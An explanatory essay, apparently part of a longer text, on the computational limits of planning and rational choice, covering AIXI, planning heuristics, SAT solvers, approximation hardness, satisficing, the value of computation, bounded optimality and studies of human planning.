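In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the original AIXI's choices are not even *limit-computable*. An answer is limit-computable if a program can find it by making a guess and revising it a finite number of times, though we may never know whether the current guess is the last one. AIXI's choices fall outside this class partly because two actions may be equally good, and no finite amount of calculation may be enough to show this. If we accept any action whose expected reward is within some small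 fixed amount of the best, the choice becomes limit-computable. This makes the ideal easier to approximate in theory, but it doesn't give an agent a way to know when to stop calculating and act.

AIXI does not solve the problem of self-simulation either. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds contains an exact copy of it. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein described ideal agents that can model one another exactly. These agents consult an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the device answers at random. No ordinary computer could do everything this device does.

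### Is it enough to predict the differences between options?

A courier choosing between a bridge and a tunnel doesn't have to predict tonight's football results, because they will be the same either way. If one option is worth A + C and the other B + C, he only needs to compare A with B. A defender of planning could therefore argue that it doesn't require simulating every future in full.

A good reply to the demand for a complete model is that an agent can leave out what doesn't matter to its decision. Boutilier and colleagues note that decision analysts often build their models by hand and omit whatever they consider irrelevant. Omitting thirty yes-or-no facts divides the number of states by about a billion. An agent can also leave most of its own workings out of the model, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse.

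But leaving things out doesn't always make it manageable to plan many steps ahead. The routes through the maze differ only in whether they end at the prize, yet a planner that can only simulate routes may have to try hundreds of millions of them.

In a chaotic world, the differences between options also grow. If the courier takes the tunnel, he disturbs the air differently than he would have on the bridge, and weeks later storms may come on different days. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we therefore don't know most of the consequences of our actions. The usual answer is that the courier has no reason to expect worse storms from one route than from the other, so these effects cancel out when he compares the two. Hilary Greaves accepted this answer for such cases in 2016, but not for cases where we have reasons to expect both good and bad lasting effects. Saving lives in a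 poor country, for example, may change the size of its population for generations, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad.

It can also be hard to tell which facts matter. We can add a locked safe to any planning problem and make opening it the new goal. The agent can open the safe only if it has a key and has already reached the original goal. Whether the key matters then depends on whether the agent can reach the original goal, so a fast method for identifying the relevant facts would also be a fast method for planning. In practice, the courier has to ignore the football results without proving that they don't matter, and he will occasionally get stuck in traffic after a match.

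## Does settling for a good enough answer make the problem easy?

Settling for a good enough answer makes many hard problems manageable, but for others even a rough answer is as hard to compute as an exact one. The hardness theorems so far are about methods that must give the exact answer on every instance. A courier may be happy with a route that is 5% too long, or with a method that occasionally fails. In 1956 Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one.

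### How a simplified problem guides a search

A planner can estimate how far it is from its goal by solving an easier version of the problem. Suppose the courier has left a customer's parcel at the depot, and his actions can make facts true but never false. When he drives to the depot, the van is both there and still at the customer's house. He can load the parcel and unload it at the house without driving back, so the simplified plan has three steps, while the real plan has four.

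The simplified plan makes no sense as a plan, but its length is a useful heuristic. Geffner explains in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* that a planner can derive this heuristic automatically for any STRIPS problem, so nobody has to invent a new one for each kind of task. The method for Horn clauses finds a simplified plan quickly, as long as no action requires something to be false. Finding the shortest simplified plan is still NP-hard, so planners use any reasonably short one.

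Now suppose ten parcels for the same house are waiting at the depot. The van is in one of two places and each parcel in one of three, so there are 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 states. The shortest plan has 22 steps: drive to the depot, load ten parcels, drive back and unload them. A planner with no heuristic might look at every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. By the time it reached the goal, it would have looked at all but at most twelve of the states, because almost all of them are closer to the start than the goal is.

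A planner with the heuristic can look only at the states one step away, move to the one with the lowest estimate, and repeat. At the start, its only option is to drive to the depot. There it has eleven options. Loading a parcel lowers the estimate from 21 to 20, while driving back leaves it at 21, so the planner loads a parcel. It continues until it has delivered everything, looking at 232 options in total. With twenty parcels, it would look at 862 options, while the number of states would rise to about 7 billion.

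This method can get stuck in a state where no option has a lower estimate. FF, a planner that Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) describe in *The FF Planning System*, then searches outwards step by step until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It beat all the other fully automatic planners at an international competition in 2000.

The estimate can also miss a dead end. Even if driving uses up fuel, the van in the simplified problem never runs out, because "there is fuel in the tank" never becomes false. So the planner may send the real van towards a place it can't return from.

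In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) examined how often these problems arise in 30 standard planning domains, which are families of similar problems such as deliveries or block puzzles. In 24 of them, the simplified problem reveals every dead end. In 12 of those 24, the planner can also find a lower estimate within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem is. FF's search would take polynomial time in these 12 domains if it used the exact length of the shortest simplified plan. It uses only an approximation, but Hoffmann reports that in many domains this guides the search in much the same way.

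A simplified problem can also help find the shortest plan, as long as the estimate it gives is never too high. For the puzzle of sliding fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame, we can pretend that tiles may slide over one another. The moves each tile needs are then the number of rows plus the number of columns it is from its place, and the real puzzle takes at least the sum of these moves. The search method A* always continues from the state with the lowest total of steps already taken and estimated steps left. If the estimate is never too high, the first plan A* completes is a shortest one, but it may have to look at exponentially many states first.

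Planners can also simplify a problem by ignoring chance. The office robot's moves succeed only 90% of the time, but it could plan as if they always worked and make a new plan whenever a move failed. Geffner notes that a planner of this type did best in the first competition for planning with chance outcomes. The approach is unsuitable when the agent can't recover from a failure, such as a robot slipping on a staircase.

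### Where some plan is easy to find and the shortest is not

Helmert (2001), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, worked out how hard several of the competition domains are. The first six rows of the table show some of his results. The last two rows come from Helmert (2006), *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*.

| Task | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
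|---|---|---|
| A robot carries balls between two rooms | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Trucks and planes deliver packages | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| A robot unlocks doors on a grid and moves keys | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| A lift takes passengers to their floors | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| The same, but some passengers need an escort or can't stop at certain floors | NP-hard | NP-hard |
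| Vehicles deliver packages with limited fuel | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Aircraft taxi around an airport without getting too close to each other | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Engineers restore power after a fault | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Planning parcel deliveries is easy if the plan can be any length, because a van can deliver the parcels one at a time, but finding the shortest plan is hard. Suppose the van leaves the depot with a parcel for each of three villages, and also has to take a parcel from the first village to the second, one from the second to the third, and one from the third to the first. It has to visit some village twice, whatever route it takes, because the deliveries between villages form a circle. With hundreds of villages and many overlapping circles, the van has to visit at least one village in every circle twice, and finding the smallest set of villages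 to revisit is NP-hard.

Helmert observed that planners like FF excel in the domains where finding some plan is easy but finding the shortest one is hard. They don't look for the shortest plan, so they avoid the hard problem. But they run into hidden dead ends in exactly the competition domains where finding any plan is NP-hard. Settling for a longer plan therefore helps a lot with deliveries but not much when fuel is limited.

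In the power network domain, engineers can find a shortest plan by opening every switch next to a fault and then closing others, one at a time, as long as each reconnects at least one more line. Yet this domain was very hard for general-purpose planners at the time. A problem can therefore be easy in theory but hard for a planner whose heuristic doesn't fit it.

### How satisfiability solvers learn from dead ends

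Modern satisfiability solvers give exact answers, but there is no guarantee that they will finish in a reasonable time. They work roughly as follows:

1. Guess whether some statement is true or false.
2. Work out what the demands now force. If all but one of a demand's alternatives are false, the last must be true.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, find the guesses that caused it, and add a new demand that rules out that combination.
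4. Undo guesses until the new demand is no longer broken, and continue from there.

Suppose a conference organiser demands that Chloe chair the Monday session if Ana and Ben both speak that day, and also demands that Chloe not chair it if they both do. The solver guesses that Ana speaks on Monday, makes eighteen guesses about other people, and then guesses that Ben speaks on Monday. Now Chloe must both chair the session and not chair it. The solver learns the demand "Ana or Ben does not speak on Monday", goes back to its guess about Ana, and immediately concludes that Ben does not speak on Monday.

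A solver that only undid its latest guess might meet the same contradiction again for each of the 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations of the eighteen irrelevant guesses. Learning the demand prevents this repetition. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced the technique in 1996 with their solver GRASP.

Each learned demand follows from earlier ones by resolution, so a solver that relies on this technique alone cannot solve large pigeonhole formulas in a reasonable time. Some solvers look for symmetries first. If two pigeons are interchangeable, the solver needs to consider only one of the two ways of placing them.

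The yearly SAT Competition gives solvers 5,000 seconds for each problem. In 2025, the best single-processor solver solved 327 out of 400 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). When a solver reports that the demands can't all be met, it has to supply a proof that a separate program can check. The 2026 winner, which combined a solver with a program that finds symmetries, solved 276 problems (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026). The problems were different, so the lower number doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The organisers want challenging problems, and even the best solvers fail on many of them.

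### Which random problems are hard?

A real timetable has a lot of structure, since most demands concern only a few people or rooms. Randomly generated 3-SAT problems can be used to test solvers without such structure. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that the difficulty of these random problems depends mainly on the number of demands per statement. Problems with few demands per statement are easy, those with about 4.3 are much harder, and those with many more are easier again.

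A demand with three alternatives fails only if all three are false, so it rules out one-eighth of the combinations of true and false. For n statements and m random demands, an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ combinations meet every demand. With 100 statements and 300 demands, the average is about 5 trillion, and a solver usually finds one quickly. With 600 demands, the average is about 0.00002, so hardly any problems have a solution, and most guesses soon lead to a contradiction.

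The change from solvable to unsolvable happens near 4.26 demands per statement, and it gets sharper as the problems get larger. Here a problem has few solutions or none, and the solver often makes many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. (The formula would put the change at about 5.2. The true value is lower because a few problems have an enormous number of solutions, which raises the average.)

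These problems are only relatively easy, however. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that if we fix the number of demands per statement above this point and let n grow, the shortest resolution proofs almost always grow exponentially, though more slowly when there are more demands per statement.

Whether typical problems are easier than the worst case suggests depends on which problems are typical. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that solvers can handle satisfiability problems from planning even when they have millions of statements and demands. But the same solvers can fail on a random problem with only several hundred statements if it has about 4.26 demands per statement.

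### How close can we get to the shortest tour?

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found a tour of 85,900 cities and proved that it is the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was known by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest length.

We can know this without knowing the shortest tour by again simplifying the problem. If we remove one leg from any tour, the remaining legs still connect all the cities, so the shortest tour is longer than the shortest network of roads that connects them. We can find that network easily by repeatedly adding the shortest road that joins two places not yet connected. Its length is a lower limit for the tour. Researchers use more elaborate simplifications to get limits within a small fraction of a percent of the shortest tour's length.

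The shortest network connecting the cities also gives us a decent tour. We walk all the way around it, using every road twice, but skip any city we have already visited. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, this tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one. In 1976 Nicos Christofides improved the guarantee to one and a half times the shortest length. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that we can get as close to the shortest tour as we like in polynomial time, though the time grows quickly with the accuracy we ask for.

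But these guarantees depend on the distances. Suppose a subway has 100 stations, and we want to know whether there is a round trip that visits each exactly once. We set the distance between neighbouring stations to 1 and the distance between any other two to 1,000,001. If such a round trip exists, the shortest tour has length 100. If not, every tour uses at least one long leg, so its length is at least 1,000,100.

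A method that always found a tour at most 10,000 times as long as the shortest would return a tour of length at most 1,000,000 whenever the round trip existed. We could then decide whether the round trip exists, which is an NP-complete problem, by checking the length of the tour. The same argument works for any other factor if we make the long distances longer. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest when distances are arbitrary.

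### When a slightly better answer is as hard as a perfect one

If we can't meet all the demands in a 3-SAT problem, we might try to meet as many as possible. Suppose each demand mentions three different statements. If we flip a coin to decide whether each statement is true or false, each demand has a 7/8 chance of being met, so with 8,000 demands we meet 7,000 on average.

We can guarantee meeting at least 7,000 demands without relying on luck. We go through the statements in order and, for each, calculate the average number of demands we would meet if we made it true or false and flipped coins for the statements not yet set. We then choose the value with the higher average. This average never falls below 7,000, and once every statement is set, it equals the number of demands we actually meet.

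Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that we can't do noticeably better. He showed how to translate any satisfiability problem into a list of demands, each with three alternatives. If the original problem has a solution, we can meet every demand on the list. If it has none, we can meet at most 7/8 of them plus a margin, which we can set in advance to be as small as we like.

Suppose a polynomial-time method were guaranteed to meet at least 88% of the demands whenever all of them could be met. We could run it on the translated list, and the original problem would have a solution if and only if the method met at least 88% of the demands. The existence of such a method would therefore prove that P equals NP. Meeting 87.5% of the demands is very easy, but guaranteeing 88% is as hard as solving the original problem.

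Håstad's theorem still covers only the worst case. Solvers can't meet far more than 7/8 of the demands on every list, but they often do on the lists that people care about.

### Why estimating a probability can be hard

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of which events directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each event. A doctor could use one to work out how likely a disease is, given a patient's symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard.

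We can see why by building a network from a satisfiability problem. A separate fair coin flip sets each statement to true or false, each demand is an event that happens if the flips meet it, and a final event happens if all the demands are met. We combine the demands two at a time to keep the tables small. The three demands we used to introduce 3-SAT each rule out a different one of the eight combinations of p, q and r, so the final event has a probability of 5/8. In general, its probability is above zero exactly when the satisfiability problem has a solution.

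We can estimate the probability of an event by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event happens. With about 10,000 runs, the estimate will be within one percentage point about 95% of the time, however large the network is. But a doctor wants the probability of a disease *given* the symptoms, so she has to discard every run in which the simulated patient has different symptoms. If a network has 100 coins and only one combination meets all the demands, we will on average keep one run in about 10³⁰.

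Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no clever trick avoids this difficulty in general. Suppose a fast method could estimate any probability, given what we have observed, with an error always below 0.5. We could then solve a satisfiability problem like this:

1. Ask for the probability that p is true, given that all the demands are met.
2. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above 0, so some solution makes p true. Make p true.
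3. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 1, so some solution makes p false. Make p false.
4. Add this choice to the observations and go on to the next statement.

Estimating a probability with a guaranteed error below 0.5 is already NP-hard, even though answering "0.5" every time guarantees an error of at most 0.5. A method with the stronger guarantee could be used to search for a solution to an NP-complete problem. If a solution exists, the search finds one, and we can easily check it. If the check fails, the problem has no solution.

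### Do heuristics explain how people manage?

Many theories in cognitive science describe the mind as solving a problem that is NP-hard. For example, one theory is that when people see an analogy, such as between an atom and the solar system, they find the best match between the parts of one and the parts of the other. The usual reply to the hardness result is that people find the match with a fast heuristic.

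In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2010), van Rooij, Wright and Wareham object that this reply is inconsistent. On some inputs, the heuristic doesn't find the best match, so it predicts that people will find a different one, while the original theory predicts that they will find the best one. If people behave as the heuristic predicts, the theory is wrong about what they compute.

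Unless P equals NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many cases. If it failed on only finitely many, we could list them in a table with their correct answers, check the table first, and use the heuristic for everything else. This would be a fast, exact method for an NP-hard problem, which can't exist unless P equals NP. Even so, people may rarely or never meet a case where the heuristic fails.

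The better defence is that the heuristic gives the right answer on all the inputs that matter to people. That may well be true, but then the theory's proponents should specify which inputs those are. The objection applies only to people who use a heuristic to explain how the mind computes a different function. It gives the courier no reason to stop using his heuristics, since he never claimed to find the shortest route.

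Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij extended the argument to Bayesian theories of the mind in 2011. Since approximating the answers is also NP-hard, we can't explain how people reason so quickly just by saying that they approximate. The three researchers recommend looking for features of the inputs that are small in everyday situations and make the problem tractable when they are small.

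A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for a feature k if some method solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a fixed number, and f can be any function of k, even an exponential one. Any exponential growth in the running time then comes only from k, so large inputs are manageable as long as k is small.

Suppose a host has invited 1,000 people and wants to withdraw at most ten invitations so that no two remaining guests are enemies. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people. But the host can pick any two enemies who are both still invited. One of them has to go, so she tries removing each in turn, and after each removal she does the same with another pair. She stops after ten withdrawals, so she considers at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of ten people. If she can withdraw k invitations, the time grows exponentially with k, as 2ᵏ, but only linearly with the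 number of pairs of enemies.

Exact inference in a Bayesian network takes polynomial time if the network is a tree, meaning that only one path connects any two events. For other networks, the time grows exponentially with how far the network is from being a tree, but only modestly with the number of events. A person could therefore reason exactly about thousands of events if the events influenced one another in a simple enough way. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's beliefs are organised like this.

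A small budget probably doesn't make planning easy, even if every action costs a positive whole number of pounds. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* classifies this problem as W[2]-complete, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. The problem is even harder if some actions are free, because a small budget then doesn't limit the number of actions. Restricting how facts depend on one another can help more, as in the tree-shaped problems that Brafman and Domshlak solved in polynomial time.

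### Why no heuristic works on everything

All the successes above depend on some structure in the problem. Loading one parcel doesn't interfere with delivering another, most contradictions in a timetable involve only a few people, and direct roads are shorter than detours. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers the case where we assume no structure.

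Suppose each of four boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are sixteen possible arrangements. Ana opens the boxes from left to right. Ben has a heuristic: after finding a prize, he opens a box next to it if he can. Whatever they have seen so far, the next box contains a prize in exactly half of the arrangements still possible. So Ben's heuristic is no better than Ana's method when averaged over all sixteen arrangements. It helps if prizes tend to be next to each other, and does equal harm if they tend to be apart.

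Wolpert and Macready proved that, for any finite set of options and possible values, all search methods that never examine an option twice perform equally well when averaged over every way of assigning values to the options. So a heuristic that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others.

The standard objection is that nobody faces problems drawn evenly from all the possible ones. On a real map, the 820 distances among the depot and the courier's forty addresses determine the lengths of all his roughly 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible routes. Swapping two neighbouring stops changes only two of the 41 legs, so a small change to a good route usually gives another fairly good one, and the courier can improve his route gradually. In almost all the cases in the theorem's average, each route has an arbitrary length unrelated to the others. Nobody could write down such a case,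 because it would take a list of about 8 × 10⁴⁷ numbers.

The objection is right that we can learn little from the theorem about how well a heuristic will do on real deliveries. But it doesn't follow that one heuristic could handle every problem people can write down. A 3-SAT problem with a thousand demands fits on a few pages, and if P differs from NP, every polynomial-time method gives a wrong answer, or none, on infinitely many 3-SAT problems.

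## How should an agent decide how long to think?

A heuristic can give the courier a decent route in a minute, but he still has to decide whether to spend another minute looking for a better one. Traditional economic theory doesn't help him, because it assumes that the chooser knows the options and their consequences and can calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that a standard of rational choice should fit the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have. He treated a limit on computation as a fact of the situation, like a limit on how fast an animal can run.

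### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Simon's example was a man selling his house who regards any offer of at least $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unacceptable. This rule can make sense even though he would rather have $25,000 than $16,000 because, as Simon pointed out, offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each one before he sees the next.

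Suppose offers are equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs him $1,250.

| Lowest offer he accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1.25 | $16,000 | $14,438 |
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $15,000 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $12,750 |

No other limit does better than $15,000. When he has an offer of $15,000, half of the possible next offers are better, by $2,500 on average. Waiting for one more offer therefore gains him $1,250 on average, which equals the cost of waiting.

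So satisficing is the best policy here, as long as the seller sets the right standard. But to calculate that standard, he needs to know how offers vary and what waiting costs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to satisficing in general. Somebody who buys the first car on the lot has set her standard too low, but working out the right standard may be as hard as finding the best car. In practice, she can adjust it as she goes, raising it if good cars are easy to find and lowering it if they aren't.

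Satisficing can save a lot of computation when the options are plans. A chess player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies to that move, and try another move only if one of the replies spoils the plan. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. The method works only if the player can recognise enough of the winning positions as won.

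### What is a calculation worth?

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good gave the name *type II rationality* to maximising expected value after allowing for the cost of deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of how a computer should choose its computations. They treated a computation as an action, whose value depends on how it might change what the agent does next:

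**Value of a computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action before thinking − cost of thinking**

Suppose the courier can take one of two jobs. Job A earns him £10. Job B earns £14 with probability 1/4 and £6 otherwise, depending on how long a route is, which he could work out from his map. On average B earns 1/4 × £14 + 3/4 × £6 = £8, so if he thinks no further, he should take A.

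If he works out the route, he will take B when it earns £14 and A when it doesn't. His expected earnings are therefore 1/4 × £14 + 3/4 × £10 = £11, £1 more than before. Working out the route is worthwhile only if he values the time and effort it takes at less than £1.

The calculation would be worth more if the choice were closer. If B had an even chance of earning £14, then on average both jobs would be worth £10 and working out the route would gain him £2. If B were almost certain to earn £14, he would take it anyway, and the calculation would gain him almost nothing. It would be worthless if B could earn either £9 or nothing, because he would take A in both cases, however unsure he was about B.

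If we leave aside the time and other resources a calculation uses, its expected value can't be negative by the agent's own probabilities, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Good proved this for free information in 1967. In this theory, the use of those resources is therefore the only reason to stop thinking.

The formula is difficult to apply to a long series of computations, because the value of one often depends on which others follow. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by considering one computation at a time and assuming that the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose B earns £18 if two roads are both short and £2 otherwise, and each road has an even chance of being short. If the courier checks one road and finds it short, B is worth £10 on average, the same as A. If the road is long, he takes A. One check therefore gains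 him nothing, so under the simplified rule he doesn't check either road.

But if he checks the second road whenever the first is short, he has a 1/4 chance of finding that B earns £8 more than A. That gains him £2 on average. If each check costs £1, he spends £1.50 on average, because he makes the second check only half the time. Together the two checks leave him 50p better off on average, although the first is worth nothing alone.

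### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Suppose working out the route for the original job B costs the courier 50p worth of time and gains him £1, leaving him 50p better off. If he first spends 60p worth of time checking that the calculation is worthwhile, he would have done better to take A immediately. He could ask beforehand whether the check is worth 60p, but answering that takes time too, and so on without end.

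The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example the statistician Leonard Savage gave in the 1960s, of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Standard decision theory requires her to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for that cost, but suspected that this would lead to a paradox, though he could not prove it.

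The regress begins only if every choice has to come from an explicit calculation. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives the example of a traveller who copies everything her companion does. If the companion knows the country better and wants the same things, copying may be the best thing she can do, even though she compares no alternatives. Similarly, the courier can follow the rule "never spend more than five minutes on the map" without calculating each morning whether five minutes is right. Following a rule stops the regress, but we still need a way to tell a good rule from a bad one.

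### Judging the program instead of the decision

In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed to judge an agent by its whole program, including whatever it does to decide how long to think. A program is *bounded optimal* for a given machine and kind of environment if no other program that runs on that machine has a higher expected score there. We don't have to subtract a separate penalty for thinking time, because a program that thinks too long acts late and gets a lower score.

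Suppose the courier faces the choice between A and B every day. Working out the route costs him 50p on the half of the days when it is easy, and £2 on the other half, when it is complicated. He could follow any of four programs.

| Program | Average earnings after the cost of thinking |
|---|---|
| Always take A | £10.00 |
| Always work out the route | £9.75 |
| Spend 40p each day to determine whether the calculation is worthwhile | £9.85 |
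| Guess at a glance, at no cost, whether the route is easy, and be right nine times in ten | £10.18 |

The third program never makes a mistake about when to calculate, yet it does worse than never calculating. The fourth is sometimes wrong about when to calculate but does best of the four. If we criticised each of its mistakes separately, we would be comparing the courier with somebody who always knew whether to calculate without spending any time deciding.

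A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best, but finding it may be intractable. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

An agent that doesn't know its deadline can sometimes meet such a standard with a simple rule. Suppose the courier has to leave as soon as his phone rings. His route planner finds better routes if he gives it more time, but he has to choose the time in advance and gets nothing if he interrupts it. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that he can run it for one minute, then two, then four, and so on, doubling the time with each run. The first five runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. If the phone rings just before the 31st minute, he still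 has the result of the eight-minute run.

He never has to estimate when the phone will ring. After the first minute, he always has a result from a run at least a quarter as long as the time that has passed. With a computer four times as fast, he would do at least as well as somebody who had known the deadline from the start.

Bounded optimality solves the regress for the agent, but the designer must search for a good program and know something about the environment the program will face. This is hard, but it is still an improvement because the designer can do the work once, before the agent has to act.

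### Can less thinking give a better answer?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple heuristics can be more accurate than elaborate calculations while taking less effort. One example is *take-the-best*, which he and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. To guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants, we use clues such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. We check the clues from most to least reliable, stop at the first one that favours one of the cities, and ignore the rest.

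In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this heuristic, take-the-best, with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on twenty sets of real data. On the data used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression dropped to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

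Regression did worse on new data because it had partly fitted chance patterns in the old data. This is consistent with Good's proof that an agent can't expect to lose by considering free information if it averages over the possible answers using its own probabilities. But if the agent estimated those probabilities from a small sample, its expectations may be wrong, and further calculation can then make its decisions worse.

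Gigerenzer calls a heuristic *ecologically rational* when it fits the environment where it is used. Suppose four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each clue outweighs all the later ones combined (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1), so take-the-best always gives the same answer as weighing all the clues. If the clues deserved equal weight, three together could outweigh the first, and the heuristic would often go wrong.

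Gigerenzer asks which heuristics work in which environments, whereas Russell and Subramanian ask for the best possible program. He doubts that most real situations have a calculable optimum. Somebody or something still has to put the clues in order, though. Ranking them by how reliable each one is alone takes little computation, but Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order that makes the fewest errors is NP-hard. Gigerenzer can reasonably reply that people need only a good order.

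### Improving a plan piece by piece

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, objects that the idea of a best plan usually makes no sense outside small, artificial problems. His example is a robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. The first office is nearer, so delivering there seems better. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be better still, but it is worse than delivering to the first office and recharging. Almost every plan has a competitor with a higher expected value, because we can nearly always add another useful errand.

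We could avoid this by comparing only *universal plans*, which cover every situation for the rest of the agent's life and so leave no room for additions. But even an agent that could distinguish situations by only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) of them.

People find good plans without considering most of these situations. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift that block. Each successful lift earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. We can make up to 300 presses, and can pay $1 between presses to see which blocks are left.

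The best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press earns an average of 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $10 − $2 = $53. A second press on a block that hasn't moved earns only $8 on average, because the block must be greasy. Everyone Pollock asked found this plan quickly. The table has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, and none of the planning programs he had surveyed could find the plan.

He therefore recommends what he calls *locally global planning*. An agent's *master plan* consists of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent looks for small changes to this plan and makes a change whenever it raises the expected value of the whole:

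**Change M to M′ if the expected value of M′ is greater than the expected value of M**

The agent has to evaluate the whole master plan because its parts can interfere with one another. Suppose a driver plans to buy petrol at one station and then discovers a cheaper one. If he only adds a stop at the second station, his plan gets worse, since he can fill the tank only once. To improve the plan, he has to replace the old stop with the new one.

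Pollock's agent will act on any plan that is better than doing nothing, but replaces it if it finds a better one before it has to act. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent stops searching once a plan meets its standard. His agent can use whatever time remains to improve the plan it has ready.

Pollock's argument shows that an agent can't wait until it has found the best plan. But the argument is less effective against bounded optimality, which compares programs by how well they do over a whole life, so adding another errand to a plan doesn't yield a better program. Pollock's rule also doesn't settle how long to look for improvements when looking takes time. We could treat his method as one kind of program and ask in which environments it does well. It would do badly where every small change makes the plan worse and only a large one would help.

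### How far ahead do people plan?

Psychologists usually infer how people plan from the choices they make, because they can't watch the planning itself. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues tested 46 people on a maze of six boxes. Each box had two exits to other boxes, and each move carried a fixed gain or loss. Most moves earned 140 or 20 pence or cost 20, but some cost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. Participants learned the maze, then planned routes of up to eight moves.

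If each move offers two choices, there are 2⁸ = 256 routes of eight moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which people seemed to imagine the steps of a plan at about 800 milliseconds each, though other recordings show a faster process, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. At the slower speed, imagining all 510 branches of an eight-move tree would take nearly seven minutes.

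Huys and colleagues found that the participants tended to stop considering a route as soon as it reached a large loss. This *pruning* can save a lot of work, because ignoring everything after a large loss on the first move removes half of the routes. But the participants also pruned when the loss was only 70 pence and the best route went through it to reach a gain of 140. Pruning clearly cost them money in such cases, so they were not carefully judging whether further thought was worthwhile.

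Other experiments suggest that people do adjust how they plan. In *resource-rational analysis*, researchers work out the best strategy for someone with a particular set of mental operations, each of which takes time or effort. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, calculated such strategies for a task in which people clicked to reveal information before choosing a route. Each click showed the researchers which part of the future the person was considering.

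The best order in which to look ahead depends on where the large rewards are. Suppose there are two routes, and each passes a nearby place worth either +4 or −4 and then a distant one worth either +48 or −48, with even chances. Without looking, each route is worth 0 on average. If we look at one nearby place, we can take that route when we see +4 and the other route when we see −4, which gains us 2 on average. Looking at one distant place instead gains us 24. We should therefore look at a distant place first, but if the large rewards were nearby, we should start there.

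Callaway and colleagues found that people changed their strategies to suit the circumstances, in roughly the same way as the calculated optimal strategy. That strategy explained their behaviour better than any single heuristic. For example, the heuristic *best-first search*, which always continues the route that looks most promising so far, was nearly optimal in some circumstances but not others. People also departed from the optimal strategy in systematic ways, which may reflect mental demands that the model left out.

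The clicks let researchers observe planning, but they may also change it, since people don't normally use a mouse to plan. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) instead studied a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Kuperwajs and colleagues put the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, far too many for anyone to examine.

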